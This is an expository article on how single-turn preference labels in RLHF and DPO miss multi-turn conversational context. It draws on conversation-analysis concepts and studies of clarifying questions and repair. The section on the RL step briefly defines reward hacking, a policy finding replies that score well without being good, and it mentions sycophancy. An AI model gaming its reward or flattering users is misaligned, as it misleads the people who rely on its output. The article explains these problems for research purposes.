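# Preference learning that ignores conversational structure and multi-turn context

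## Concepts from conversation analysis and preference learning

In preference learning, people or other models compare a chat model's candidate replies, and training shifts the model towards the replies they choose. Usually, a rater reads a conversation up to some point and picks one of two possible next replies. Conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that works from recordings and detailed transcripts of ordinary talk, studies how each turn relates to the next and how people notice and repair misunderstandings over several turns. A training signal that covers one reply at a time might therefore miss much of what makes a conversation work. Researchers have reported that chat models ask too few questions, handle corrections badly, abandon sound positions under pressure and give harmful answers when users lead them there step by step. Showing that single-reply training data causes these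 failures requires evidence beyond the fact that they occur.

An invented exchange illustrates most of the vocabulary. A user applying for a research job pastes a letter of recommendation from a former manager into a chat, along with a writing sample that ends with a list of twenty references. The user types, "Can you shorten the reference?" The model returns the reference list, cut to eight entries. The user writes, "No, I mean the letter from my manager." The model returns the letter at half its length.

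A turn is one message from one party, and a round is a user message and the model's reply. The exchange therefore has four turns and two rounds.

### Turns, and what one turn shows about the last

*A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) proposed a small set of ordered rules for how speakers take turns. Listeners can usually predict where a turn might end. At that point, if the speaker has selected someone to go next, for example by asking them a question, that person has the right and the obligation to speak. If the speaker has selected nobody, whoever starts first takes the turn. If nobody starts, the speaker may continue, and the same rules apply again at the next possible ending. The rules cover one handover at a time. Unlike in a debate or a ceremony, nobody decides beforehand how long a turn will be or what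 it will contain.

In a chat window, the send button ends the turn and user and model alternate strictly, so rules about who speaks next are almost unnecessary. However, each turn still constrains the content of the next.

Much of that hold comes from adjacency pairs. An adjacency pair is a sequence of two turns by different speakers in which the first part calls for a particular kind of second part. A question calls for an answer, an invitation for an acceptance or a refusal, and a greeting for another greeting. "Can you shorten the reference?" is a first part, in this case a request. The model's shortened list is the right kind of second part because it grants a request, but the user was making a different one.

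By producing a second part, a speaker also shows how they understood the first. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, shows how much a single word can display. Someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine" shows that they took the other speaker to have finished, and that they heard a question asking for a description rather than a yes or no. By choosing "Fine" over "terrible" or a story, they also show how much they thought the question was asking for. Usually such displays confirm that the parties understand each other, and nobody remarks on them.

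When a reply displays a wrong understanding of the previous turn, the first speaker can see the mistake. The shortened list is the user's first evidence that the model misunderstood the request. Sacks and colleagues point out that analysts can use the same evidence. They can check their reading of a turn against how the next speaker understood it, without guessing at intentions. This method depends heavily on later turns. A transcript that stops after the model's first reply contains the shortened list but not the user's "No", which identifies the list as a misunderstanding.

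### Repair

Repair is the set of practices by which speakers deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The piece of talk being repaired is called the trouble source. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), chose the term "repair" over "correction" because the practices cover much more than mistakes. A speaker searching for a name is doing repair, although there is nothing yet to correct. Speakers also rework phrases that contained no audible error (one changes "the bell" to "the doorbell" midway) and leave obvious errors unrepaired, so the number of repairs is a poor measure of the number of errors.

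There are four types of repair, because either the speaker of the trouble source ("self") or anyone else ("other") can start a repair, and either can complete it.

| Type | How it might look in the exchange about the reference |
|---|---|
| Self-initiated self-repair | The user types "the reference, I mean the letter" |
| Other-initiated self-repair | The model asks "Which reference?" and the user answers "The letter" |
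| Self-initiated other-repair | The user types "the, what's it called, the thing my manager wrote" and the model supplies "the recommendation letter" |
| Other-initiated other-repair | The user types "the reference list from my manager" and the model replies "You mean the letter?" |

Any of these can fail. A speaker who cannot find the name, or whose listener has not caught the remark, sometimes just gives up.

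Opportunities to start a repair come in a fixed order. The speaker can start one during the turn that contains the trouble, or just after that turn could be complete. The other party can start one in the next turn, and the original speaker can in the turn after that. Schegloff and colleagues found that nearly all repairs begin within these three turns, and that the order favours self-repair. Speakers fix most trouble before anyone else can speak. Listeners hold back, often leaving a short silence in which the speaker may still notice the problem. When they do speak, they mostly point out the trouble and let the speaker fix it. In one recording, Ken says that someone likes "that waiter over there". Al, who evidently knows the right word, only replies "Wait-er?", and Ken says "Waitress, sorry."

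A user can delete and rewrite a typed message before sending it, so a chat model never sees much of the repair that a listener would hear in speech. Users and models therefore have to rely more on the later opportunities for repair.

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, measured how often people use the next-turn opportunity. They recorded informal talk among families and friends in 12 languages from 8 language families, including Mandarin, Siwu (a language of Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours they found 2,053 cases, or about one every 1.4 minutes. They counted only repair that the other party initiates, so the rate for all repair must be higher. The talk was also relaxed and mostly face to face, and there are reasons not to expect the same rate in a chat window. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary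 Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites a 2016 finding by Corti and Gillespie that people initiate repair less when they know they are addressing an artificial agent. Repairs may also stall in writing, since *Conversational repairs on Reddit* describes them as widely initiated but often uncompleted.

Dingemanse and colleagues also studied the forms these initiations take. An open request ("Huh?") signals only that there is a problem. A restricted request ("Who?") identifies the part that needs fixing, and a restricted offer ("She had a boy?") gives the speaker a candidate to confirm. In every language studied, people tended to choose the most specific form they could manage. The researchers estimate that open requests made up 39% of initiations when nothing interfered with the talk and 78% when there was noise. If a first attempt failed,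 people rarely used an open request for the next. This is considerate, because "Huh?" takes the listener almost no effort but usually obliges the speaker to repeat everything. The same scale applies to a chat model's questions. A user can answer "Do you mean the letter?" with a yes, but has to work out what was unclear before answering "Could you clarify?"

In the invented exchange, the model replies without asking anything, its reply exposes the misreading, and the user then explains what the original request meant. This is third-position repair, in which a speaker corrects a misunderstanding that the other party's reply has revealed. It is the most common kind of repair that begins later than the next turn, according to *Third turn repair*. Schegloff calls it the last defence of mutual understanding that the structure of conversation provides. It has up to four parts, in a regular order.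 The speaker opens with "no" or "oh", accepts any apology or excuse for the misunderstanding, rejects the wrong reading ("I don't mean...") and then makes the repair itself, usually beginning with "I mean".

One of his examples comes from a civil defence headquarters during an emergency. A press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open, and he starts pointing them out, thinking she means the shelters. She tells him she means the roads. He says "Oh!", is silent for eight seconds, checks that she wants the closed ones, and begins listing streets. Her repair reopens the question, and the engineer gives a different answer.

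Schegloff argues that the opening "no" begins a repair and does not signal disagreement, because the speaker goes on to repair their own earlier talk, not the other party's. A user who writes "No, I mean the letter" is the authority on what the request meant. But when a user writes "No, that's wrong" about a date or a sum, the trouble source is the model's answer, the user is the "other" in the repair, and the user may be mistaken. Both messages arrive in the third turn of a chat, and research on models does not always distinguish them. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, class a user's "Are you sure?" as third-position repair, counting from the user's opening question, although the user is questioning the model's answer.

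### Common ground

People use repair to fix misunderstandings in conversation, and psychologists of language call the shared understanding they are trying to maintain common ground. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) define common ground as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. They argue that people cannot begin to coordinate on content without a great deal of it, and that they have to update it moment by moment.

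The participants in a conversation can't inspect their common ground directly, so each relies on its own presuppositions about what the others already accept. *Contributing to Discourse* notes that these presuppositions differ between participants, though usually not drastically. In the example, even a small difference wasted a round, because "the reference" could only mean the letter to the user, but the model's reply took it to mean the list.

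A grounding act is a turn, or part of one, that builds or checks common ground, such as a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. "Do you mean the letter or the list?" would have been both a grounding act and what conversation analysts call an other-initiated repair. If the model had begun its second reply with "Got it, the letter", that would have been a grounding act but not a repair. People carry on once they believe they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand, even if they aren't certain, so a request to send the letter to an employer calls for more checking than a request to shorten it. What people say and accept also commits them, and others can hold them to those commitments until they openly withdraw them.

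### Two meanings of "preference"

Conversation analysts and machine learning researchers use the word "preference" to mean quite different things. In conversation analysis it describes structure, and a preferred response is the one that the design of the previous turn favours. *Repair*, an overview of the field, uses the example of an invitation, where accepting is preferred and rejecting is dispreferred. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks state that their use of the term has nothing to do with the participants' motives, so a guest who accepts while dreading the party still gives the preferred response. Speakers usually give preferred responses promptly and plainly, while dispreferred responses tend to come late, after a pause or a "well", and often with a softening phrase or an excuse.

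After an assessment ("That was a good film"), agreement is usually preferred. Pomerantz (1984), in *Agreeing and disagreeing with assessments*, studied when this holds. The best-known exception is self-criticism, such as "I was hopeless tonight", after which disagreement is preferred.

Correction follows a similar pattern. Schegloff and colleagues observed that people who understand a remark well enough to correct it mostly let it pass and take whatever turn was due next. When they do correct it, they often phrase the correction as a guess or a joke, and recipients tend to hear it as disagreement. Talk between adults and children seems to be the one exception, though the data are limited. Open correction appears to be more common there and may help teach beginners.

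A rater's preference is a judgement of quality, and it can conflict with the structural preference for agreement. Suppose the user says the manager's letter is perfect, but it is three pages long and the employer accepts only one. "It's a strong letter, though they only take one page" is a dispreferred response, a disagreement delayed by a compliment. A careful rater would mark it as better than simple agreement. A hasty rater might choose the agreement, in which case the rater's preference would match the structural one. How often raters do that is an empirical question about raters, which can't be answered from findings about conversational structure.

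### From preference pairs to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic procedure, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one component of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Models also learn by imitating example replies, and by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. According to Lambert, preference training mainly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A released model's habits in long conversations may come from any of these stages, so an argument about their causes needs to tell the stages apart.

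Preference learning uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a conversation history h, two candidate replies, A and B, and a label showing which reply the rater judged better. For the request in the example, A might be "Do you mean the letter or the reference list?" and B might be the shortened list. The history can contain one message or fifty. The rater usually judges only the next reply, without seeing how the conversation continues, and this judgement is called a single-turn label.

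A reward model turns many such choices into a score r(h, y) for any reply y to any history h. The standard way to fit one uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ( r(h, A) − r(h, B) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. If the rater marked A as the better reply, training adjusts the reward model to minimize −log σ( r(h, A) − r(h, B) ). This quantity is about 0.13 when A leads by 2 and about 2.13 when A trails by 2, so the pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong change it most.

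Since these probabilities depend only on the difference between two replies' scores, adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a given history doesn't change them. The comparisons rank replies to the same history, but they don't directly show whether one history is better for a conversation to have reached than another.

In the reinforcement learning step, researchers call the model under training the policy, written π(y | h): a rule that assigns a probability to each reply given the history. The procedure runs in a loop. It draws a history from a stored set, has the policy write a reply, scores the reply with the reward model, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model is only an approximation of what raters want, and a policy free to move anywhere will eventually find replies that score well without being good, a problem known as reward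 hacking. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from π₀, the model as it stood before this step:

maximise the average of r(h, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₀. A larger β penalizes this movement more heavily.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. It starts from a mathematical fact: the policy that maximises the objective above has a known form. Writing π′ for that best policy,

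π′(y | h) = π₀(y | h) · e^(r(h, y)/β) / Z(h)

Here Z(h) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for history h add up to one. Solving the equation for the score gives

r(h, y) = β log( π′(y | h) / π₀(y | h) ) + β log Z(h)

So a policy already implies a score for every reply, up to a term that depends only on the history. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both replies answer the same history, so the Z(h) terms cancel, and training comes down to minimising

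−log σ( β log( π(A | h) / π₀(A | h) ) − β log( π(B | h) / π₀(B | h) ) )

Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other, measuring each against its probability before training. DPO needs only the stored pairs and the two sets of probabilities, so it takes less compute and is simpler to run than the full reinforcement learning loop. The cancellation holds only while A and B share a history. Two conversations that begin with the same request have different histories once their first replies differ.

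## What a single-turn preference label records and leaves out

A dialogue's history grows with every round, so developers have to split the dialogue into separate preference pairs before they can train on it.

### How a dialogue becomes training examples

In the usual setup, as Lambert describes it, a rater chats with the model until the interface shows two candidate replies, then marks the better one. Raters often answer on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but training uses only which reply they preferred. They normally judge only the reply to the last message of a conversation. Some developers collect a judgement on every reply and continue the conversation from the chosen one.

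Suppose a rater did this for both rounds of the exchange about the reference, and in round 1 preferred the shortened list to a question. The dialogue would yield two training examples.

| Example | History | Reply marked better | Reply marked worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | The pasted documents and "Can you shorten the reference?" | The reference list, cut to eight entries | "Do you mean the letter or the reference list?" |
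| Round 2 | All of round 1, with the shortened list as the model's reply, then "No, I mean the letter from my manager" | The letter at half its length | The letter with one sentence removed |

Unrolling turns a dialogue of H rounds into up to H examples, each with a fixed history and two candidates for the next reply. The model takes the earlier turns as input, but the training objective masks them, so the loss is computed only on the candidate replies. Lambert warns that careless unrolling can bias the data. For instance, a thirty-round conversation could supply thirty overlapping examples, while a one-round conversation could supply only one.

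When developers train on existing conversation datasets, they often treat everything up to and including the latest user message as one long prompt and optimise only the last reply, as *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes. The researchers who introduced DPO did this with Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains conversations between raters and a model.

In both recipes, the rater and the model can read the whole history. A careful rater can mark down a reply that contradicts something the model wrote three rounds earlier, or one that ignores a correction. The label format does not prevent raters from noticing these errors. If a model trained this way still contradicts itself, its raters may have overlooked contradictions, or its data may have contained few long histories.

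The rater chooses between replies without seeing how the conversation continues. In the example, the user's "No" appears in the round 2 history, but the round 1 label still marks the list as the better reply because the procedure doesn't revise earlier labels. The conversation continued from the list, so nobody found out how the user would have answered the question.

### One decision or many

Reinforcement learning researchers call the single-turn set-up a contextual bandit. The agent sees a context, acts once and receives feedback on that act, so the horizon H, the number of decisions before the episode ends, is 1. Here the context is the history h, the act is the reply y, and the model is trained to produce replies with a high score r(h, y). A fifty-round conversation becomes fifty separate problems, each ending after one reply.

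The alternative is a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in sequence. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, and Gao and colleagues both formulate conversation this way. Let hₖ be the history when the model writes its reply in round k. One round then works as follows:

1. The policy draws a reply yₖ from π(y | hₖ).
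2. The user writes the next message xₖ₊₁, a random draw from U(x | hₖ, yₖ), where U stands for the user's behaviour.
3. The history becomes hₖ₊₁ = (hₖ, yₖ, xₖ₊₁).

After H rounds the whole conversation receives a score R, or a rater compares it with another whole conversation. The user's message is a random transition, because the same reply can draw different reactions and the model controls only half of what enters the history. The value of a reply is therefore an average over possible continuations:

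Q(hₖ, y) = average of R over conversations that reach hₖ and continue with y, with π writing the later replies and U the user's messages

With a horizon of 1, there are no continuations to average over, so Q is the score of the reply itself. Over several rounds, a reply's Q can differ from its immediate appeal.

Labels on single replies could still work in principle. If raters always chose the reply with the higher Q, training on their choices would push the policy towards replies that lead to better conversations. The weakness is that raters would have to know how the conversation would be likely to go after each reply.

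### What the rater would have to predict

Lang and colleagues use the clarifying question as an example. A chatbot should usually answer a query directly, but when it lacks the information to answer well, asking for details may be better. A rater comparing the two replies cannot tell which is better without seeing how the user reacts to the question and what the model does with the answer. Labels on intermediate replies could therefore introduce what the researchers call "destructive biases". Their second example is bargaining, where a seller's high opening price looks like a mistake on its own but may be sensible as part of a plan to raise the final price.

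Some invented numbers show how much the rater has to estimate. Score a conversation 1 if the user gets the right document at once, 0.9 if they get it after one question, and 0.6 if they get it after a wrong guess and a correction. A model that guesses correctly with probability p earns on average

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4p

Asking earns 0.9, so asking is better whenever p is below 0.75. The rater sees none of these quantities, only a finished piece of work and a question that has not yet produced anything. The 0.9 also assumes that the model handles the user's answer properly. If the model would often return the wrong document anyway, guessing may be better, so the right label for a question depends on which model asks it.

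Even from a single turn, raters who have used chatbots can often predict how a user would respond. Developers also give raters long instructions covering many corner cases, which could tell them to favour a clarifying question when a request has two plausible readings. Such a rule helps when the situation is easy to recognise, but it helps less with a tutor's hint or a seller's opening price, whose value depends on how a particular person reacts. Double-turn preferences show raters the next exchange before they choose, so raters have to predict less of the conversation.

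It also matters who the rater is. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes the prompt should also label the replies. In the example, the person who wrote the request knows that "the reference" meant the letter and would reject the shortened list. An outside rater has to guess, just as the model did. But prompt writers may also reward a model for praising their opinions and drafts, so separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy. However, Lambert considers multi-round collection impractical if the person writing the prompts cannot also choose between the replies, because the conversation has to go on in real time.

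### Histories written by another model

Gao and colleagues identify a problem that would remain even if every rater had perfect foresight. The histories in a stored dataset contain replies from whichever model was running when the data was collected, but in use the trained model responds to histories that contain its own replies. Because of this mismatch, called covariate shift, a model with low error on the stored histories may still behave badly on the new ones.

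The shift between training and use begins in round 2. A user's opening message doesn't depend on the model, so training and use can match in round 1. After that, each history contains the model's replies and the user's reactions to them. Suppose the dataset came from an older model that never asked questions. Its histories would contain many guesses and corrections, but never a user answering the model's question. If the new model learns to ask questions, it will soon have to continue conversations that include its own question and the user's answer, which it wasn't trained to do.

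Fresh candidate replies do not solve this problem. In the recipe that Gao and colleagues describe, the current model may write both candidates, but it writes them in response to an old conversation history.

Research on imitation learning, in which a learner copies a teacher's actions, indicates how such a mismatch can compound. In the classic result, as Lambert presents it, the learner departs from the teacher with probability at most ε per step, measured on situations that the teacher produces. The learner's expected total loss over L steps can then grow in proportion to εL², because one early mistake leads to an unfamiliar situation, where further mistakes are more likely. Correcting the learner in situations that it reaches on its own can reduce the growth to εL. With ε = 0.01 and L = 20, εL² is 4 and εL is 0.2. Lambert cites the bound when discussing models that learn from another model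 token by token, but treats it as an analogy, because language models predict probabilities over many possible tokens and the theorem assumes a simple match or mismatch. The bound supports the idea that errors may accumulate over a conversation, but doesn't show how fast.

The size of the shift depends on how developers collect the data. When raters talk to a recent version of the model, the histories resemble the ones it will produce later. Lambert describes a widespread assumption in the field that the best preference data comes from the current family of models, and says developers often collect it in batches as training proceeds. Collecting data this way reduces covariate shift, but raters still see no more of how the conversation continues. Conversely, a dataset could show raters complete conversations but take them from another model, which may leave the covariate shift in place.

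### Labels for replies and labels for conversations

Preference labels can cover more than the next reply. The main ways to do this differ in how much the two candidates share and how much the rater sees.

| Kind of label | What the two candidates share | What the rater compares |
|---|---|---|
| Next reply | The whole history | One reply with another |
| Branches from a shared prefix | The history up to a chosen round | Two conversations that ran to their end after different replies in that round |
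| Whole chain | Only the opening question | Two complete conversations |

Branching two conversations from a shared prefix comes closest to measuring Q. Gao and colleagues show that the difference between the conversations' final scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q between the replies where they split, and they built their training algorithm, REFUEL, on this result. The estimate is correct on average, but a single pair can mislead, since one conversation may have gone better only because its user happened to be more cooperative.

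*INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared labels for the next reply, called prefix preferences in the paper, with labels for whole conversations. Its dataset contains conversations that mix text and images, built from 15,604 opening questions. Language models wrote both the follow-up questions and the answers. Human annotators rated individual rounds on four qualities, such as coherence with the context, and then rated each whole conversation on five others, such as whether it completed the task. Judge models trained on these labels captured human preferences better when they learned from single rounds than from whole conversations.

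Even when it rewards the wrong thing, a judgement on one reply is easier to learn from than a judgement on five rounds. The longer judgement takes in everything that happened, but it is still one comparison, and the judge has to work out which of the five replies mattered.

Replacing the human raters with existing AI models would not have solved the problem. Chen and colleagues found that AI raters agreed with humans about 60% of the time on individual rounds and noticeably less often on whole conversations. In a separate test, five models from 2024 and 2025 chose the better of two options, and matched the human choice 50–54% of the time for rounds and 51–55% for conversations. Guessing would give 50%, so the models did poorly at both, and the test shows no advantage for shorter judgements. All of these conversations included images, so AI raters may do better on plain text.

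### How large the gap is

In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that compares a model's reply to an instruction at the end of a conversation with the same model's reply to that instruction alone. They took instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of replies to single prompts, and put each one at the end of a conversation of up to eight rounds on related topics. Every user message could stand alone, so the earlier rounds gave the model extra material but were never needed. GPT-4.1 then judged the two replies against each other. A score of 50% means that they were equally good.

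Nine of the ten models scored below 50%. The researchers also compared each model's replies with a fixed set of replies from an older GPT-4 model. The last column below gives the change in the resulting score between bare instructions and conversations.

| Model | Wins against its own single-prompt replies | Change in score against fixed replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% | −0.8 |
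| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | −1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% | −5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | +2.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0% | −7.7 |

The two measures do not agree well. Llama 3.1 8B lost to itself about 60% of the time, yet scored slightly higher in conversation when its opponent was the fixed set. Length may be one reason, because AI judges tend to favour longer replies and Graf and colleagues corrected for this only in the comparison with the fixed set. A model that writes more briefly once a topic is under way would lose to its own longer replies without having become less helpful. The gap is probably real for some models, such as Olmo 3.1 32B and GPT-5 Chat, which did worse on both measures, but the first column alone may exaggerate it.

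Another model wrote the earlier replies in every test conversation, so the benchmark contains a form of covariate shift. When Graf and colleagues replaced those replies with weaker ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the scores of the models they had trained changed by at most about two points.

Their training experiments bear more directly on the cause. Olmo 3 7B, tuned with DPO on preference pairs that had only single-message histories, won 35.0% of comparisons with itself. Adding 20,000 synthetic conversations raised this to 44.2%. The added pairs had ordinary labels on the next reply, with a stronger model writing the preferred reply and a weaker model the rejected one, so a good part of the gap closed without any information about what came afterwards. Some of the gain did not require conversations. Adding 10,000 conversations raised the win rate to 40.9%, and adding the same conversations cut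 down to one user message each still raised it to 38.9%. About two-thirds of that improvement therefore came from extra chat data of any length.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found much less benefit from longer histories. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, once on pairs with single-message histories and once on pairs with multi-round histories. They built both sets of pairs the same way, from scores that a larger model gave to individual replies. Using multi-round histories instead of single-message ones raised the model's score by 0.7 on the second round of MT-Bench, a test of 80 two-round dialogues, but did not improve its scores on single-prompt benchmarks.

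Whether a gain of 0.7 is large depends on the scale. It would be large on MT-Bench's 1-to-10 scale, where all of the study's improvements together raised the model's overall score by 0.85, from 6.38 to 7.23. He and colleagues also converted scores to a 100-point scale for averaging, and on that scale 0.7 would be tiny. They call the gain "marginal", which better fits the 100-point scale.

On either reading, the result is evidence against simply collecting more multi-round histories and labelling them as before. It does not test labels that take later turns into account, because the scoring model's input never included those turns. He et al. suggest that current benchmarks give too little weight to multi-round ability.

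If a reward model cannot identify a good reply late in a long interaction, a policy trained on its scores will not learn to write one. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could do this, using 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured form of counselling, each with six sessions. The reward model received a summary of earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the latest turns. It then had to rank the counsellor's actual reply above one that a language model had written with a subtle flaw, such as judging the client or weakening their hope. In a harder version, it had to rank the counsellor's reply above four flawed ones at once.

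The 16 reward models chose correctly in 65–86% of pairs and in 40–73% of the harder cases. Their averages over the two tasks ranged from 52.57% to 76.73%. Zhou and colleagues take the drop on the harder cases as a sign that pairwise tests overestimate reward models. Some drop is inevitable, though, because a model that is right in 86% of pairs would win four independent comparisons in a row only about 55% of the time. The model with that pairwise accuracy was right in 67% of the harder cases.

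The figures also don't show that length was the obstacle. Three licensed practitioners judged a sample of 200 pairs and agreed with the benchmark's answer in 86%, 92% and 94% of them, so the best reward model came close to the lowest of the three. That model's average also rose from 75.8% in early sessions to 81.2% in late ones, although most of the other models did worse on the harder task in the middle and later sessions. The benchmark has no matching cases with short histories, so the errors may come from the general difficulty of judging counselling.

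*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on multi-round interaction, distinguishes static evaluations, in which the user's messages are set beforehand, from interactive ones, in which each new message depends on the model's last reply. MT-Bench is static because its second question stays the same whatever the model answered to the first. A model that had learned to ask for missing information would gain nothing from asking, because nobody would supply it. The TURNWISE conversations and the counselling cases are also fixed in advance. All three studies can measure how well models use a history, but none can credit a reply whose benefit comes a round later. Measuring what raters miss by not seeing later turns requires an experiment in which someone answers the model's question.

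## Clarifying questions and common ground

Raters usually judge a clarifying question before the user has answered it, so preference training may lead models to ask too few questions or ask them at the wrong moments. Researchers have looked for this effect by comparing models with people, testing models before and after preference training, and changing how much of the conversation a label covers.

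### Models in the expert's place

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared human experts' messages with those GPT-3.5 wrote at the same points in the same conversations. The study used 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which crowdworkers gave emotional support, teachers taught English, and people tried to persuade others to donate to charity. For each expert message, GPT-3.5 received all the preceding messages and an instruction, such as to play a therapist, and wrote its own version. GPT-4 then labelled both versions for three grounding acts: follow-up questions, clarifying questions, and messages that contain only an acknowledgement.

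On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. The gap varied a lot between settings, as the share of expert messages containing each act shows.

| Setting | Follow-up questions (people / GPT-3.5) | Acknowledgements (people / GPT-3.5) | Clarifying questions (people / GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.9% / 1.1% | 3.1% / 0% |
| Teaching | 12.0% / 11.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 3.8% / 0.6% |
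| Persuasion | 8.2% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% | 0.3% / 0% |

In teaching, the model asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did. Even people rarely asked clarifying questions, so most of the acts the model left out were follow-ups and acknowledgements.

Shaikh and colleagues also measured whether models and people used grounding acts at the same points, because a model that asked a question after every message would score well on frequency but annoy users. They used Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-3.5 averaged about 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and almost exactly 0 for clarifying questions. Pairs of therapists and counsellors who continued the same 50 emotional-support conversations also agreed only partly, with a κ of 0.36 for follow-ups, 0.29 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarifying questions, although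 the last figure is based on only four questions.

### Before and after preference training

To look for a cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, first to imitate example conversations and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference pairs labelled by an AI model. They saved ten versions during each stage and repeated the emotional-support test on each. Agreement with people, measured by κ, showed no trend during imitation but fell during DPO. The correlation between the amount of DPO training and κ was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifying questions.

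They also tested Archangel, a set of existing Llama 7B models preference-trained on human feedback. Some were trained with DPO and others with PPO, a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. Each cell below gives the share of messages containing the act, then κ.

| Model | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral before DPO | 20.0%, 0.18 | 12.1%, 0.27 | 0.5%, 0.12 |
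| Mistral after DPO | 16.0%, 0.15 | 19.1%, 0.19 | 0.9%, 0.10 |
| Llama before preference training | 15.2%, 0.19 | 16.7%, 0.29 | 2.2%, 0.14 |
| Llama after DPO | 11.2%, 0.12 | 16.1%, 0.18 | 2.1%, 0.05 |
| Llama after PPO | 12.1%, 0.13 | 14.1%, 0.20 | 2.6%, 0.07 |

The Mistral run doesn't support Shaikh and colleagues' conclusion that preference training reduces grounding acts. Follow-ups became rarer, but acknowledgements and clarifying questions became more common, and the three together rose from about 33% of messages to 36%. Clarifying questions rose only from roughly five to roughly ten in 1,100 messages. Agreement with people about where to use these acts fell for all three, so the run is better evidence that training worsens their placement than that it makes them rarer. The Llama models are better evidence of a reduction, since most of their rates fell, although PPO slightly raised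 the rate of clarifying questions.

The preference data is one possible explanation. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of the preferred replies contain a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones, so DPO on these pairs would tend to discourage questions. These figures count every kind of question, including rhetorical ones and closing offers of more help. They also don't explain why replies with questions were rejected more often. The AI judge may have scored replies lower for asking questions, or weaker models may have asked more questions and had their replies rejected for other reasons.

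These experiments link the loss of agreement to preference training on particular datasets. They don't isolate the effect of single-turn labels, because no model in the comparison was trained on labels that took later turns into account. Single-turn labels that favoured well-placed questions might have had the opposite effect.

Shaikh and colleagues also tried prompting GPT-3.5 to clarify, follow up and acknowledge, without overdoing it. The model asked more questions, but not reliably where people would. Follow-ups rose from 10.8% of messages to 42.3%, compared with 27.9% for humans. Their agreement with human placement (κ) rose from 0.12 to 0.26, still below the 0.36 between two people. Clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.2% of messages, but their κ was −0.02, slightly worse than random placement.

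### Logs of real use

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied how people use chat models outside the laboratory. They had GPT-4o-mini label turns in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and in logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used MultiWOZ, a crowdsourced collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant.

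| Measure | Chat model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users' turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistants' turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Users' turns that repair or reword a request | 23% | 7% |
| Users' follow-ups for each follow-up by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Assistants' turns that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Models reportedly clarify three times less often than humans, but that figure compares models with their own users. People who played the assistant clarified as rarely as the models. A user's "Can you make it longer?" also counts as a follow-up, so part of the gap in follow-ups may exist because users give instructions and models carry them out.

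The repair figures are stronger evidence of a problem. Users made corrections or reworded things about three times as often with a chat model as with a human assistant, although the researchers caution against direct comparison because the tasks differed. Some users also gave up on a conversation and tried again. Among people with several WildChat sessions, 10.7% of sessions began by repairing or rewording a request from the previous half hour.

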